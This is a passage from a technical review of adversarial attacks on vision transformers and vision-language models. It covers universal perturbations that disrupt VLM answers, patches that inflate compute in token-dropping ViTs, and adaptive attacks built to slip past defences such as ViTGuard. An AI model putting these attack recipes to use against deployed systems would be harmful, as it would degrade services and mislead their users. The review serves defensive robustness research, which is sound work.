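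But the four attacks share more than their effect on attention. The perturbation passes through a CNN and five earlier layers before it changes the scores in the last encoder layer, and it corrupts the features in all of them. Queries, keys and values are also projections of the same tokens, so pixels that change the scores change the values too. The attack might succeed mainly because it pushes the features far from their normal state, and any demanding optimisation target might do the same. The random-noise control can't exclude this, because the noise wasn't optimised to change anything.

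Two other results make it likely that the features are part of the explanation. Perturbations made for DETR-R50 cut DINO-R50's mAP from 49.2 to 12.19, and those made for DINO-R50 cut DETR-R50's from 42.1 to 12.35. The two detectors compute attention differently, but both begin with a ResNet-50. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that they could delete almost any single block from a trained ViT without much loss, so it would be surprising if corrupting attention in one layer ruined a detector's performance. However, they tested classifiers, and a detector may depend more on its last encoder layer.

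A better control would use the fact that adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged. An attacker could aim to raise every score in a layer by 5. If the attack hit this target exactly, it would change the queries or keys but none of that layer's attention weights, so a collapse in detection would have to come from the features.

In Yahn and colleagues' results, attention and errors changed together. As AFOG progressed, the attention maps in DETR's last encoder layer lost their connection to the objects, although the attack's loss used only the predictions. In the examples where AFOG failed, the maps kept their structure. Broken attention could explain this pattern by causing the errors, but so could broken features that caused both the errors and the changes in attention.

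### Measuring which parts of an encoder are weakest

Most vision-language models use a ViT as the vision encoder and feed its output tokens to a language model. In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the Lipschitz proof) compared attention weights, queries, keys and values to find the best part of the encoder to attack. They tested each in the early, middle and late layers and in all layers at once.

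For each choice $C$, they trained a universal perturbation, a single pattern $\delta_C$ to add to any image, that changed the chosen components as much as possible. They then measured how far the language model's internal state moved. If $\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{x}, p)$ is the state in its last layer at the final token of the input, for image $\mathbf{x}$ and prompt $p$, the representation robustness (RR) score is

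$$\text{RR} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x},p}\left[\cos\big(\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{x}+\delta_C, p),\; \mathbf{h}(\mathbf{x}, p)\big)\right].$$

A score of 1 means the attack did not change the direction of this state, and a lower score means a weaker component. The table gives the RR score for image classification, followed by the attack's success rate in percent.

| Component and layers | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
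|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, middle | 0.757 / 88.3 | 0.839 / 67.5 | 0.900 / 80.2 |
| Queries, middle | 0.926 / 35.8 | 0.730 / 92.3 | 0.872 / 92.1 |
| Keys, middle | 0.825 / 48.0 | 0.739 / 91.5 | 0.878 / 90.2 |
| Values, middle | 0.410 / 93.6 | 0.733 / 93.7 | 0.856 / 96.0 |
| Values, early | 0.851 / 65.5 | 0.838 / 62.7 | 0.889 / 90.3 |
| Values, late | 0.917 / 36.2 | 0.814 / 66.4 | 0.865 / 91.6 |
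| Values, all layers | 0.977 / 21.8 | 0.902 / 40.5 | 0.892 / 88.9 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that values in the middle layers are the most vulnerable to attack. The difference is large on LLaVA-1.5, but on InstructBLIP the middle-layer queries and keys are about as vulnerable as the values, and on Qwen2.5-VL most of the differences are small. Even on LLaVA-1.5, attacks on queries and keys worked better in the early layers than in the middle ones.

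The last row of the table gives some reason for caution in interpreting the RR score. Attacking the values in every layer of LLaVA-1.5 succeeded only 21.8% of the time, even though the attacker could have used the same pixels that succeeded 93.6% of the time. A high RR score can mean that the language model tolerates changes to a component, or that the optimiser failed to change the component much. Reporting how much each perturbation changed its target component would help distinguish these explanations.

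Kim and colleagues also compared only the parts of attention and did not attack the MLP blocks, which might be even more vulnerable. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) found that adversarial effects in ViT-B appear earlier and spread further in the MLP blocks than in the attention blocks.

Other work supports attacking the values, though not the choice of middle layers. In *V-Attack*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make vision-language models mistake one object for another, such as a dog for a cat. They perturbed images to change the values in the last block of several CLIP encoders, then tested the images on models whose weights the attack had not used. This worked better on every model than an otherwise identical attack on the finished tokens. They argue that attention mixes information from the whole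 image into a token, while the token's value still mostly describes its own patch. In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) also report that steering an encoder's values towards a chosen target made their attack more successful.

### One perturbation for every image

The attack that Kim and colleagues built on these measurements, VEV-UAP, maximises the cosine distance between clean and attacked values in the chosen layers $L$:

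$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/255}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}||L|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in\mathcal{X}}\sum_{l \in L}\left(1 - \cos\big(V_l(\mathbf{x}),\, V_l(\mathbf{x}+\delta)\big)\right).$$

$\mathcal{X}$ is a set of 200,000 ImageNet photographs, and $L$ is layers 14 to 17 for the CLIP encoder in LLaVA. Training uses neither the language model nor any text, and took 3.2 hours for the CLIP encoder, compared with about 20 hours for attacks that backpropagate through the whole vision-language model.

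They tested five models on captioning and on naming the main object in an image, and four models on five question-answering benchmarks. For comparison, they adapted three older attacks on the encoder's final output to produce universal perturbations too. In the naming task, an attack succeeds if the new answer's similarity to the old one, as measured by a text encoder, is below 0.9. The table compares VEV-UAP with the best of the older attacks, with results in percent. VQAv2 is a benchmark of questions about photographs.

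| Model | Naming: no attack | Naming: older attack succeeds | Naming: VEV-UAP succeeds | VQAv2 score: no attack | VQAv2 score: older attack | VQAv2 score: VEV-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.4 | 29.9 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 69.6 | 0.3 |
| LLaVA | 22.1 | 67.9 | 97.5 | 56.6 | 43.8 | 2.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.5 | 62.9 | 94.1 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 46.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 42.5 | 79.2 | 89.9 | – | – | – |
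| Qwen2.5-VL | 20.4 | 78.8 | 96.4 | 78.8 | 45.7 | 42.8 |

The first column is nonzero because a model can give two different answers to the same unaltered image. MiniGPT-4 does this so often that its 89.9% is weaker evidence of the attack's effect than it seems.

A VQAv2 score of 0.3% is worse than guessing, since many of the questions need only a yes or no. Kim and colleagues report that both LLaVA models often produced repetitive or meaningless phrases, so the attack disrupted their ability to answer at all. Qwen2.5-VL still gave coherent but wrong answers, and on that model VEV-UAP was only 3 points stronger than the older attack.

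One perturbation works on several models if they share a vision encoder. The pattern made for EVA-CLIP fooled both InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which combine that encoder with different language models. Saving the images as high-quality JPEG files cut the attack's success in the naming task from 96.1% to 49.3% on LLaVA-1.5, but only from 96.4% to 88.5% on Qwen2.5-VL.

The advantage over attacks on the encoder's output may be limited to universal perturbations. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked the output with a separate perturbation for each image. With a limit of about 13 grey levels, they changed the meaning of the description at least 93% of the time on four models, including a small Qwen2.5-VL. They used a different measure of success, but the output is evidently easy to attack when the attacker can tailor the perturbation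 to each image.

VEV-UAP also blurs attention inside the language model, which the attack never targets. Corrupted values initially cause this blurring. It may then add to the errors, but the attention maps can't show how much.

### Concentrating attention and dispersing it

An attacker who concentrates attention on one token also controls what that token passes on. With collaborative patches, one patch directs the attention and another supplies the content. *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (Alam et al., 2025), a later version of that work, reports that these patches also reduce detection accuracy to zero in a system that combines several camera views. Dispersing attention instead gives each query an average of all the values. This removes information about where things are but adds no specific false content, so it seems better suited to making a detector miss objects than to forcing a chosen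 label.

The evidence that corrupted attention causes errors is strongest for attacks that concentrate attention on one token. When Lovisotto and colleagues restored the token at which they had aimed DETR's queries, detection recovered almost completely. But restoring the token changed both its key and its value, so the recovery may not be due to attention alone. For the patches that Gu and colleagues made without an attention loss, the attention maps show only that attention and errors changed together.

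However, *PatchGuard* (2025) argues that attention spread over many tokens is harder to attack than sparse attention, and reports that a ViT was less vulnerable on brain scans where its attention was more widely spread. This doesn't contradict the detector results, because a model that normally spreads its attention may cope with a spread that would harm a model trained to concentrate it. But dispersion needn't cause errors, since Jain and Dutta's smallest scaling factor must have made attention almost even in an adversarially trained ViT, with little loss of clean accuracy.

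A good way to test whether corrupted attention causes a model's errors is to change the attention without changing the image. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports such a test on a vision-language model, in which restoring suppressed attention on the attacked image cut the attack's success from 88% to 26%. For A-SAGE and the detector attack, researchers could go further by separating the effects of the attention weights $A$ and the values $\mathbf{v}$, which together produce a head's output, $A\mathbf{v}$. They could combine the weights from the attacked image with the values from the clean one, and then do the reverse. If the first combination caused most of the errors, the corrupted attention would be to blame, and if the second did, the corrupted values would be.

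## Perturbations that make a token-dropping transformer slow: SlowFormer and DeSparsify

All the attacks described so far, whether they use one patch or a faint universal pattern like VEV-UAP, are designed to make the model's output wrong. But in some ViTs the amount of computation depends on the image, so an attacker can try to increase that computation instead.

DeiT-S uses about 4.6 billion floating-point operations (4.6 GFLOPs) on every image, however simple or complex. Token-dropping models reduce this computation by removing, partway through the network, tokens that seem unimportant. *A-ViT* (Yin, Vahdat and colleagues, 2021) reduced DeiT-S to 3.6 GFLOPs this way. Accuracy fell only from 78.9% to 78.6%, and a GPU could process 38% more images per second.

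### Three ways to choose tokens

A-ViT reads its decision from a single entry of each token. If $z_{l,1}^j$ is the first entry of token $j$ after layer $l$, the token's halting score is

$$h_l^j = \sigma(\gamma z_{l,1}^j + \beta),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model adds up the scores from layer to layer and drops the token once the total reaches a threshold just below 1. Yin and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 5 and $\beta$ to −10. An entry of 2 therefore gives a score of 0.5, and the model drops the token after two layers. An entry of 1 gives a score of only 0.007, which adds up to less than 0.1 over 11 layers, so the token survives to the end. An attacker who can lower this one number slightly in every token can keep them all.

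ATS, from *Adaptive Token Sampling For Efficient Vision Transformers* (2021), relies on the class token's attention. Each image token gets a share

$$S_j = \frac{a_{0j}\|\mathbf{v}_j\|}{\sum_{i \ge 1} a_{0i}\|\mathbf{v}_i\|},$$

where $a_{0j}$ is the attention weight that the class token gives to token $j$. ATS lays the shares end to end along a line from 0 to 1, picks evenly spaced points on it, and keeps each token that contains at least one point. Suppose four tokens have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the points are at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. Three points land on the first token and one on the third, so two tokens survive. If every share were 0.25, all four would.

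AdaViT instead trains a small decision network in front of each transformer block. This network determines which image patches and attention heads to use, and whether to skip the block's attention or MLP part.

### The losses

*SlowFormer* (Navaneet, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024) trains one adversarial patch to paste onto any image. It measures 64 by 64 pixels, sits in the top left corner, and covers 16 of the 196 image patches. The attacker knows the model's weights and optimises the patch on the ImageNet training set.

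Against A-ViT, they reverse part of the model's own training loss. A-ViT learns to drop tokens early by minimising

$$L_{\text{ponder}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_j (N_j + r_j),$$

where $K$ is the number of tokens, $N_j$ is the layer at which the model drops token $j$, and $r_j$ is 1 minus the sum of the token's earlier scores. A second term, $L_{\text{distr}}$, keeps the average halting scores close to a bell curve around a target depth. The attacker minimises

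$$-(\alpha_d L_{\text{distr}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{ponder}}),$$

which contains nothing about the label. Adding the classification loss preserves the right answer, and subtracting it encourages a wrong one.

For AdaViT, the attacker maximises the squared shares of patches, heads and blocks that the model keeps. For ATS, the patch has to make the class token's attention even, so the loss in each head is

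$$\sum_{j}\left(a_{0j} - \frac{1}{N}\right)^2.$$

Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DeSparsify*, pursue the same goal with a faint perturbation and make preserving the label part of the standard attack:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/255}\; L_{\text{atk}} + \lambda L_{\text{cls}}.$$

$L_{\text{cls}}$ is the cross-entropy between the model's outputs on the attacked and clean images, and $\lambda$ is 0.0008. For ATS, $L_{\text{atk}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the shares $S_j$ and an even distribution, averaged over the layers. For AdaViT, it is the squared distance between each decision and "keep". For A-ViT, it pushes the running total of halting scores towards zero for as long as a token is active:

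$$L_{\text{atk}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n \le N_j}\left(\sum_{l \le n} h_l^j\right)^2.$$

The published formula reverses the condition on $n$, so it would penalise only the layers after the model has dropped the token. The explanation beside it makes clear that Yehezkel and colleagues meant the version above.

### How much computation comes back

The two papers use different test images and accuracy baselines. Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization*, a survey, put them on a common scale, the share of the saved computation that an attack undoes:

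$$\text{AS} = \frac{F_{\text{attack}} - F_{\text{min}}}{F_{\text{max}} - F_{\text{min}}}.$$

$F_{\text{min}}$ is the token-dropping model's computation on clean images, and $F_{\text{max}}$ is the same model's computation without dropping, which is 4.6 GFLOPs here. The table gives the survey's figures for "Small" models, except that accuracy comes from the original papers. The survey's own accuracy losses for DeSparsify seem to come from runs with a limit of 32 grey levels, while its GFLOPs come from runs with a limit of 16.

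| Mechanism | GFLOPs, no attack | SlowFormer: GFLOPs | SlowFormer: savings undone | SlowFormer: accuracy | DeSparsify: GFLOPs | DeSparsify: savings undone | DeSparsify: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT | 3.70 | 4.60 | 100% | 78.8 → 2.3 | 4.60 | 100% | 92.8 → 91.8 |
| ATS | 3.10 | 4.00 | 60.0% | 79.2 → 1.0 | 4.20 | 73.3% | 88.5 → 88.2 |
| AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.20 | 40.4% | 77.3 → 0.4 | 3.27 | 43.4% | 83.6 → 82.5 |

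Two papers misreport these percentages as increases in computation. Yehezkel and colleagues write that their attack increases ATS's floating-point operations by 74%, and Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, repeat the range of 44–100% as a rise in GFLOPs. Operations actually rise by 36% for ATS, 45% for AdaViT and 29% for A-ViT. A-ViT loses all its savings but has the smallest rise because it had saved the least.

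AdaViT's low score is partly due to a limit on how much computation any image can trigger. Its decision networks use no tokens in blocks 4, 10 and 12 even on clean images, and the attack couldn't reactivate them. When Navaneet and colleagues let their patch cover the whole image, computation reached only 4.18 GFLOPs. With that figure as the maximum, SlowFormer undid 49% of the savings.

Yehezkel and colleagues suggest that a mechanism becomes more robust as it uses more parameters, and that ATS is even less vulnerable because it relies on attention that wasn't trained to choose tokens. Their results don't support the second part, since ATS lost a larger share of its savings than AdaViT. The survey by Goyal and colleagues reverses the suggestion and describes ATS as the more brittle design. The three mechanisms differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what makes one more robust than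 another.

SlowFormer patches that cover fewer than 16 tokens can still slow the model. On A-ViT with ViT-Tiny, a 32-pixel patch undid 90% of the compute savings, and a patch the size of one token undid 27%. One token is only 0.5% of all the tokens, so the patch must be changing the halting scores of other tokens through attention. The 64-pixel patch also undid all the savings at five random locations. However, the attack assumes that each patch is used at the location where it was trained, so this doesn't show that a trained patch works at other locations.

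Patches designed to cause errors reduce the computation ATS uses. When Navaneet and colleagues trained a patch only to make ViT-Small misclassify images, the model's computation fell from 3.1 to 2.4 GFLOPs. They suspect that such a patch draws the class token's attention, leaving smaller shares for the other tokens. If so, an attack like Attention-Fool would speed up an ATS model as well as cause errors, and slowing the model down would require spreading attention out.

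### Slowing a model without changing its answer

SlowFormer's standard patch ruins accuracy, which might alert the victim. When Navaneet and colleagues added the classification loss to the attack on A-ViT with ViT-Tiny, the patch still raised computation from 0.87 to 1.23 GFLOPs, undoing 92% of the savings, but accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 68.5%. A patch of random noise left accuracy at 70.8%. The attacker can therefore exploit a ViT's division into patches, and the attention between them, with little loss of accuracy, so someone who monitors only accuracy would have little reason to suspect an attack.

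A-ViT may be unusually easy to attack in this way. Yin and colleagues found that setting one random entry of every token to zero lowered DeiT's accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The entry that controls halting therefore probably has little effect on the predicted label, so an attacker can change it almost freely. ATS has no such entry, because the attention that selects tokens also builds the class token.

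DeSparsify's results for reusable perturbations mostly fit this explanation. The table gives GFLOPs and accuracy in percent for DeiT-S.

| Perturbation | A-ViT | ATS | AdaViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.57 / 92.8 | 3.09 / 88.5 | 2.25 / 83.6 |
| One per image | 4.60 / 91.8 | 4.20 / 88.2 | 3.27 / 82.5 |
| One per class | 4.07 / 79.8 | 3.40 / 83.7 | 2.94 / 80.0 |
| One for all images | 3.85 / 85.6 | 3.31 / 84.4 | 2.71 / 77.6 |
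| One 64-pixel patch for all images | 4.60 / 71.0 | 3.68 / 4.6 | 3.00 / 20.0 |

The universal patch undoes all of A-ViT's compute savings and leaves most of its answers right. With ATS, it undoes only 40% of the savings and eliminates almost all of the accuracy. When ATS runs on another architecture, T2T-ViT, the patch lowers accuracy by just 5 points but undoes only 17% of the savings.

Even the per-image attack on ATS may preserve labels less reliably than the table suggests. Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *MOAT*, reran it on DeiT-Small with a limit of 8 grey levels and the same $\lambda$. Computation rose from 3.12 to 3.98 GFLOPs, close to the 3.90 that Yehezkel and colleagues had measured at that limit. But accuracy fell from 83.5% to 65.1%, whereas Yehezkel and colleagues reported a fall from 79.7% to 75.1%.

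The attacker also needs to know which mechanism the model uses. Perturbations made for one mechanism mostly failed on the others. However, optimising against all three at once raised ATS to 3.83 GFLOPs and A-ViT to 4.52 GFLOPs.

### From operations to time and energy

GFLOPs are a theoretical measure of computation, and there is less evidence of practical harm. In Yehezkel and colleagues' tests, only ATS removed tokens from the computation. The tested versions of A-ViT and AdaViT set dropped tokens to zero and processed them anyway, so attacking them had almost no effect on the hardware.

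On ATS, the per-image attack raised memory use by 37%, energy use by 72% and the time per image by 8%, from 12.8 to 13.8 milliseconds. But the same model took only 10.9 milliseconds with ATS switched off. Choosing which tokens to drop takes time too, and on that GPU it took more time than dropping them saved, so there was no speedup for the attack to undo.

The energy figure also looks unreliable. With a limit of 32 grey levels, the attack forced 4.42 GFLOPs of computation instead of 4.20, but energy rose by only 25%. On the smaller DeiT-t, random noise alone raised measured energy by 53% but GFLOPs by only 7%.

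Navaneet and colleagues took no measurements on hardware. They give the example of a delivery robot that uses about 100 watts and would lose almost 20% of its battery life if an attack added 20 watts. The robot has two processors of almost 20 watts each. If these draw 40 watts at full computation and power rises in proportion to GFLOPs, as the paper assumes, an attack that returned A-ViT on ViT-Small from 3.7 to its full 4.6 GFLOPs would add only about 8 watts. In a 2023 version of the paper, Navaneet and colleagues also concede that engineers should design such systems for the slowest case, so processing easy images faster may be worth little, and the attack would then do harm mainly by increasing power use.

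### Training, filtering and capping

Navaneet and colleagues tried adversarial training on A-ViT with ViT-Tiny. They kept a pool of patches, pasted a random one onto the training images, and added a new patch to the pool five times per epoch. Against a SlowFormer patch, the retrained model used 1.01 GFLOPs instead of 1.26 and kept 65.8% accuracy instead of 4.7%. The attack still undid about a third of A-ViT's compute savings. They don't report how the retrained model performs on clean images, so we don't know whether the defense hurts performance there.

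MOAT filters the model's input without changing the model. It resizes each image by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, and compresses the result as a JPEG. On DeiT-Small with ATS, this reduced the share of savings that DeSparsify undid from 60.6% to 7.5%. But it lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.5% to 76.5%, a large loss when most images are not attacks.

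Goyal and colleagues argue that randomness and JPEG rounding make it hard for an attacker to adapt to MOAT, but they didn't test an adaptive attack. Gu, Gao and colleagues describe such a test on a related system, which sends difficult images from a device to the cloud. Attackers defeated all twelve filters the researchers tried, including JPEG compression, median filtering and random resizing, by optimising through them. MOAT is also untested against adversarial patches, and a 3 by 3 filter seems unlikely to erase a pattern 64 pixels wide.

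Capping the number of tokens doesn't require detecting an attack. Yehezkel and colleagues limited the tokens in each block to the average number that clean images use in that block. When an image exceeded the limit, they removed either random tokens or those with the lowest confidence. The table gives GFLOPs under the per-image attack.

| Mechanism | Clean images | No cap | Cap, lowest confidence removed | Cap, random removal |
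|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATS | 3.09 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.04 |
| AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.27 | 2.36 | 2.16 |
| A-ViT | 3.57 | 4.60 | 3.95 | 3.57 |

Removing the least confident tokens didn't reduce accuracy on clean images, and removing random tokens lowered it by about a point. The 3.95 GFLOPs for A-ViT is odd, because a cap at the clean average should keep computation near 3.57 GFLOPs whichever tokens it removes.

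As Gu, Gao and colleagues point out, a cap harms legitimate inputs that need more tokens than it allows. Average results might barely change even if the cap hurt a few cluttered photographs. Yehezkel and colleagues also give no accuracy for attacked images under the cap. An attacker who can't increase the number of tokens might still influence which ones the model keeps, for example by making it confident about the background so that it discards the object.

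DynamicViT keeps a fixed share of tokens, so an attacker can't increase their number. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, its "Small" version used 3.4 GFLOPs and reached 78.3% accuracy, against 3.6 GFLOPs and 78.6% for A-ViT. At least on ImageNet, then, varying computation by image brings little benefit to justify the risk.

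## How well defences hold against these attacks

A defence can score well simply because the attack used to test it was not designed to overcome it. A fairer test is an adaptive attack, whose designer knows how the defence works and can optimise against it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) note in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* that adaptive attacks broke several published defences against adversarial patches. Four kinds of defence for ViTs perform very differently on this test: adversarial training, detection, altering suspicious tokens, and certification.

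### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes only the weights, which a white-box attacker already knows, so any white-box attack on the finished model is an adaptive test. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{x},y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(\mathbf{x}+\delta),\, y\big)\right].$$

The inner step of adversarial training attacks each training image within an allowed set $\Delta$, usually changes of up to a few grey levels per colour value. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model still gets the label right. PGD makes the inner step slow, so fast versions use a single FGSM step instead.

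That shortcut can fail suddenly. Within a few epochs, accuracy against PGD attacks may drop to almost zero while accuracy against FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. Teymourian and colleagues found that such a model withstands perturbations of the size used in training but fails at some smaller sizes. They prevent this failure by varying the step size.

Fu and colleagues ran Patch-Fool on two small models trained with a fast version. The table gives accuracy in percent.

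| Model | Training limit, in grey levels | Clean | PGD, 2 grey levels | 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | Ordinary training | 72.02 | 0.08 | 4.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeiT-Ti | 2 | 67.43 | 40.06 | 19.75 | 5.85 | 0.52 |
| DeiT-Ti | 4 | 66.35 | 41.83 | 22.48 | 6.25 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary training | 71.78 | 0.00 | 12.66 | 2.60 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 60.13 | 37.18 | 23.48 | 11.58 | 2.69 |

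The PGD results show that the adversarial training did not collapse, but robustness to faint changes carries over only partly to adversarial patches. With a training limit of 4 grey levels, DeiT-Ti gained 42 points under PGD, 18 against one patch and less than 1 against four. This is unsurprising, since a patch attack with no limit on pixel changes can alter a pixel 64 times as much as the training attack could, and training never included tokens as unusual as the ones Patch-Fool makes.

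Fu and colleagues conclude that the trained DeiT-Ti is still more vulnerable than the trained ResNet-18, but the gap is clear only when the attacker rewrites two or more patches. With one patch, the gap was almost 9 points before training and is one point after it, which is within the sampling error on 2,500 images.

Larger models and longer training have since made ViTs much more robust to faint perturbations. In 2021, Bhojanapalli and colleagues' ordinarily trained ViT-B/16 kept at most 14.3% accuracy when perturbations were limited to one grey level. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 keeps 49.7% at four grey levels under AutoAttack. Swin-L keeps 62.3%, and ConvNeXt-L, a CNN of nearly the same size, keeps 60.1%. Both models appeared on RobustBench, a public leaderboard,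 in February 2025. With 1,000 test images, the gap between them is too small to show that either architecture is more robust.

Those figures cover only norm-bounded perturbations. Reznik and colleagues also generated images that pairs of robust models classified differently, and asked people to choose between the two labels. Each model agreed with people about half the time, but the average had to be one half because exactly one model in each pair could match each answer. The results for 17 other robust models, which were not used to generate the images, are more informative. These models agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A model can therefore withstand small perturbations and still draw the boundaries between categories differently from people.

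### Detecting attacked images

Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024), in *ViTGuard*, leave the classifier unchanged and try to recognise attacked images. They hide a random half of the image patches and let a masked autoencoder, a network trained only on clean images, fill them in from the rest. This should erase part of an attack, so the ViT should respond quite differently to an attacked image $\mathbf{x}$ and its reconstruction $\mathbf{x}'$. Two detectors measure the difference:

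$$d_{\text{attn}} = \|\mathbf{r}_l(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbf{r}_l(\mathbf{x}')\|_2, \qquad d_{\text{cls}} = \|\mathbf{z}_l^0(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbf{z}_l^0(\mathbf{x}')\|_2.$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_l$ is the class token's attention to the image, computed by attention rollout up to layer $l$, and $\mathbf{z}_l^0$ is the class token. ViTGuard flags an image as adversarial if either distance exceeds its threshold. One random mask could easily miss an adversarial patch, so against patch attacks Sun and colleagues run the autoencoder twice to reconstruct the whole image.

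The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on a ViT-Base model with 16-pixel patches that the two detectors caught together. The first figure is for a false-alarm rate of 1% on clean images, and the second is for a rate of 5%. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are datasets of small images with 100 and 200 classes respectively.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
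| PGD | 95.6 / 99.7 | 89.8 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 100.0 |
| C&W | 83.0 / 98.0 | 93.5 / 99.8 | 86.7 / 96.4 |
| Patch-Fool, four patches | 99.7 / 100.0 | 99.7 / 99.9 | 93.4 / 97.3 |
| Transfer from a ResNet-18 | 87.0 / 98.8 | 92.5 / 99.8 | 43.2 / 86.8 |

Sun and colleagues' detection of Patch-Fool is impressive, but they tested only small images, at most 64 pixels wide before enlargement. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, even a detector with a 1% false alarm rate raises about ten false alarms for every attack. Reconstructing each image took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for classifying it.

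The attention detector's performance also depends on the architecture. On CaiT, it ranked a Patch-Fool image above a clean one only 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The class token detector did so 90% of the time.

ViTGuard did face an adaptive attack. Sun and colleagues added both distances to the C&W loss, so that the attacker looks for an image that fools the model and hardly changes when the autoencoder reconstructs it:

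$$\min_{\mathbf{x}^{adv}}\; L_{\text{CW}} + \beta_{\text{attn}}\sum_l d_{\text{attn}}^{(l)} + \beta_{\text{cls}}\sum_l d_{\text{cls}}^{(l)}.$$

With the detector set to a 1% false alarm rate, this attack fooled the model and escaped detection on 24.3% of CIFAR-100 images and 11.6% of Tiny-ImageNet images. At a 5% rate, the figures were 6.7% and 5.6%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the attack fails, but the CIFAR-100 result at the 1% rate is concerning. The ordinary C&W attack got at most about 7% of its images past the detector at that setting, so knowing the defence more than tripled the attacker's success.

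On Tiny-ImageNet, the adaptive attack gained almost nothing over ordinary C&W, which already evades detection with 10% to 13% of its images. Its search was probably poor, because even with the detector switched off it fooled the model only 42.4% of the time, whereas ordinary C&W nearly always succeeds. The extra terms evidently conflict with the aim of causing an error, a problem that gradient projection solved for Patch-Fool. An attacker could also average the gradient over many random masks. The adaptive test used only faint perturbations, so nobody knows how ViTGuard would do against a patch designed to evade it.

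### Altering suspicious tokens

*STRAP-ViT* describes a defence that changes a few tokens before they reach the first transformer layer. It passes the entries of each token through a softmax to get a distribution $p_t$, and compares this with $q_t$, the average distribution at the same position in clean images. The anomaly score is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$s_t = \sqrt{H\!\left(\tfrac{p_t+q_t}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q_t)},$$

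where $H$ is entropy. The score is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. The defence picks the two to eight tokens with the highest scores and transforms them. It can limit a token's length, contract it towards a fixed point, or replace it with its softmax. For each token, it draws a random selection of these operations and applies them in random order.

The reported results are strong. On ImageNet, the defence lowers a ViT-B/16's clean accuracy only slightly, from 80.5% to 80.1%. A 40-pixel patch made with Brown and colleagues' method reduces accuracy to 3.6% without the defence and 78.8% with it. Against two other patch attacks, LAVAN and GDPA, the defended model's accuracy is 79.2% and 77.2% respectively.

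There are several reasons to be cautious about the paper's results. The figures for two, three and four simultaneous patches are identical to those for single GDPA patches of three sizes, and one accuracy is given as 100.3%. The paper recommends transforming enough tokens to cover at least half the adversarial patch, but it gives an example with two tokens, which cover 512 pixels, at most 32% of the smallest single patch tested.

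A 40-pixel patch touches at least nine tokens. If the defence transforms only two, an attacker who knows this could make two tokens extremely anomalous as decoys and put the harmful content in the others. The randomness is a modest obstacle, because three operations allow only 15 ordered combinations and the attacker can average over them. The defender could make averaging harder by also randomising each operation's settings.

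In the paper's own adaptive test, the attack keeps the patch's anomaly score below the highest score in the clean image and optimises through the transformations. This lowered accuracy by up to 15% from the clean baseline, whereas the ordinary 40-pixel patch lowered it by less than 2 points. The paper gives no patch size, number of steps or table for this test, and none of its experiments use Patch-Fool or Attention-Fool.

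*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* applies a similar idea to individual neurons. Its defence, NeuroShield-ViT, finds neurons that matter on attacked images but not on their clean versions, and multiplies those neurons' activations by a small factor such as 0.1. The paper reports 77.8% accuracy on attacked images. An attacker who knows which neurons were chosen could optimise the attack against the modified network so that it relies on other neurons.

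### Certified defence

A certified defence replaces the adaptive test with a proof. Salman and colleagues classify many copies of an image, each showing only one vertical column 19 pixels wide, and return the label with the most votes. A 224-pixel image gives 224 copies, because the column can start at any pixel and wraps around the edge. A square patch $m$ pixels wide can touch at most

$$\Delta = m + b - 1$$

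columns of width $b$. For a 32-pixel patch, which covers about 2% of the image, that is 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 copies. If $n_c$ copies vote for the winning label $c$, no patch of that size can change the result as long as

$$n_c > \max_{c' \ne c} n_{c'} + 2\Delta.$$

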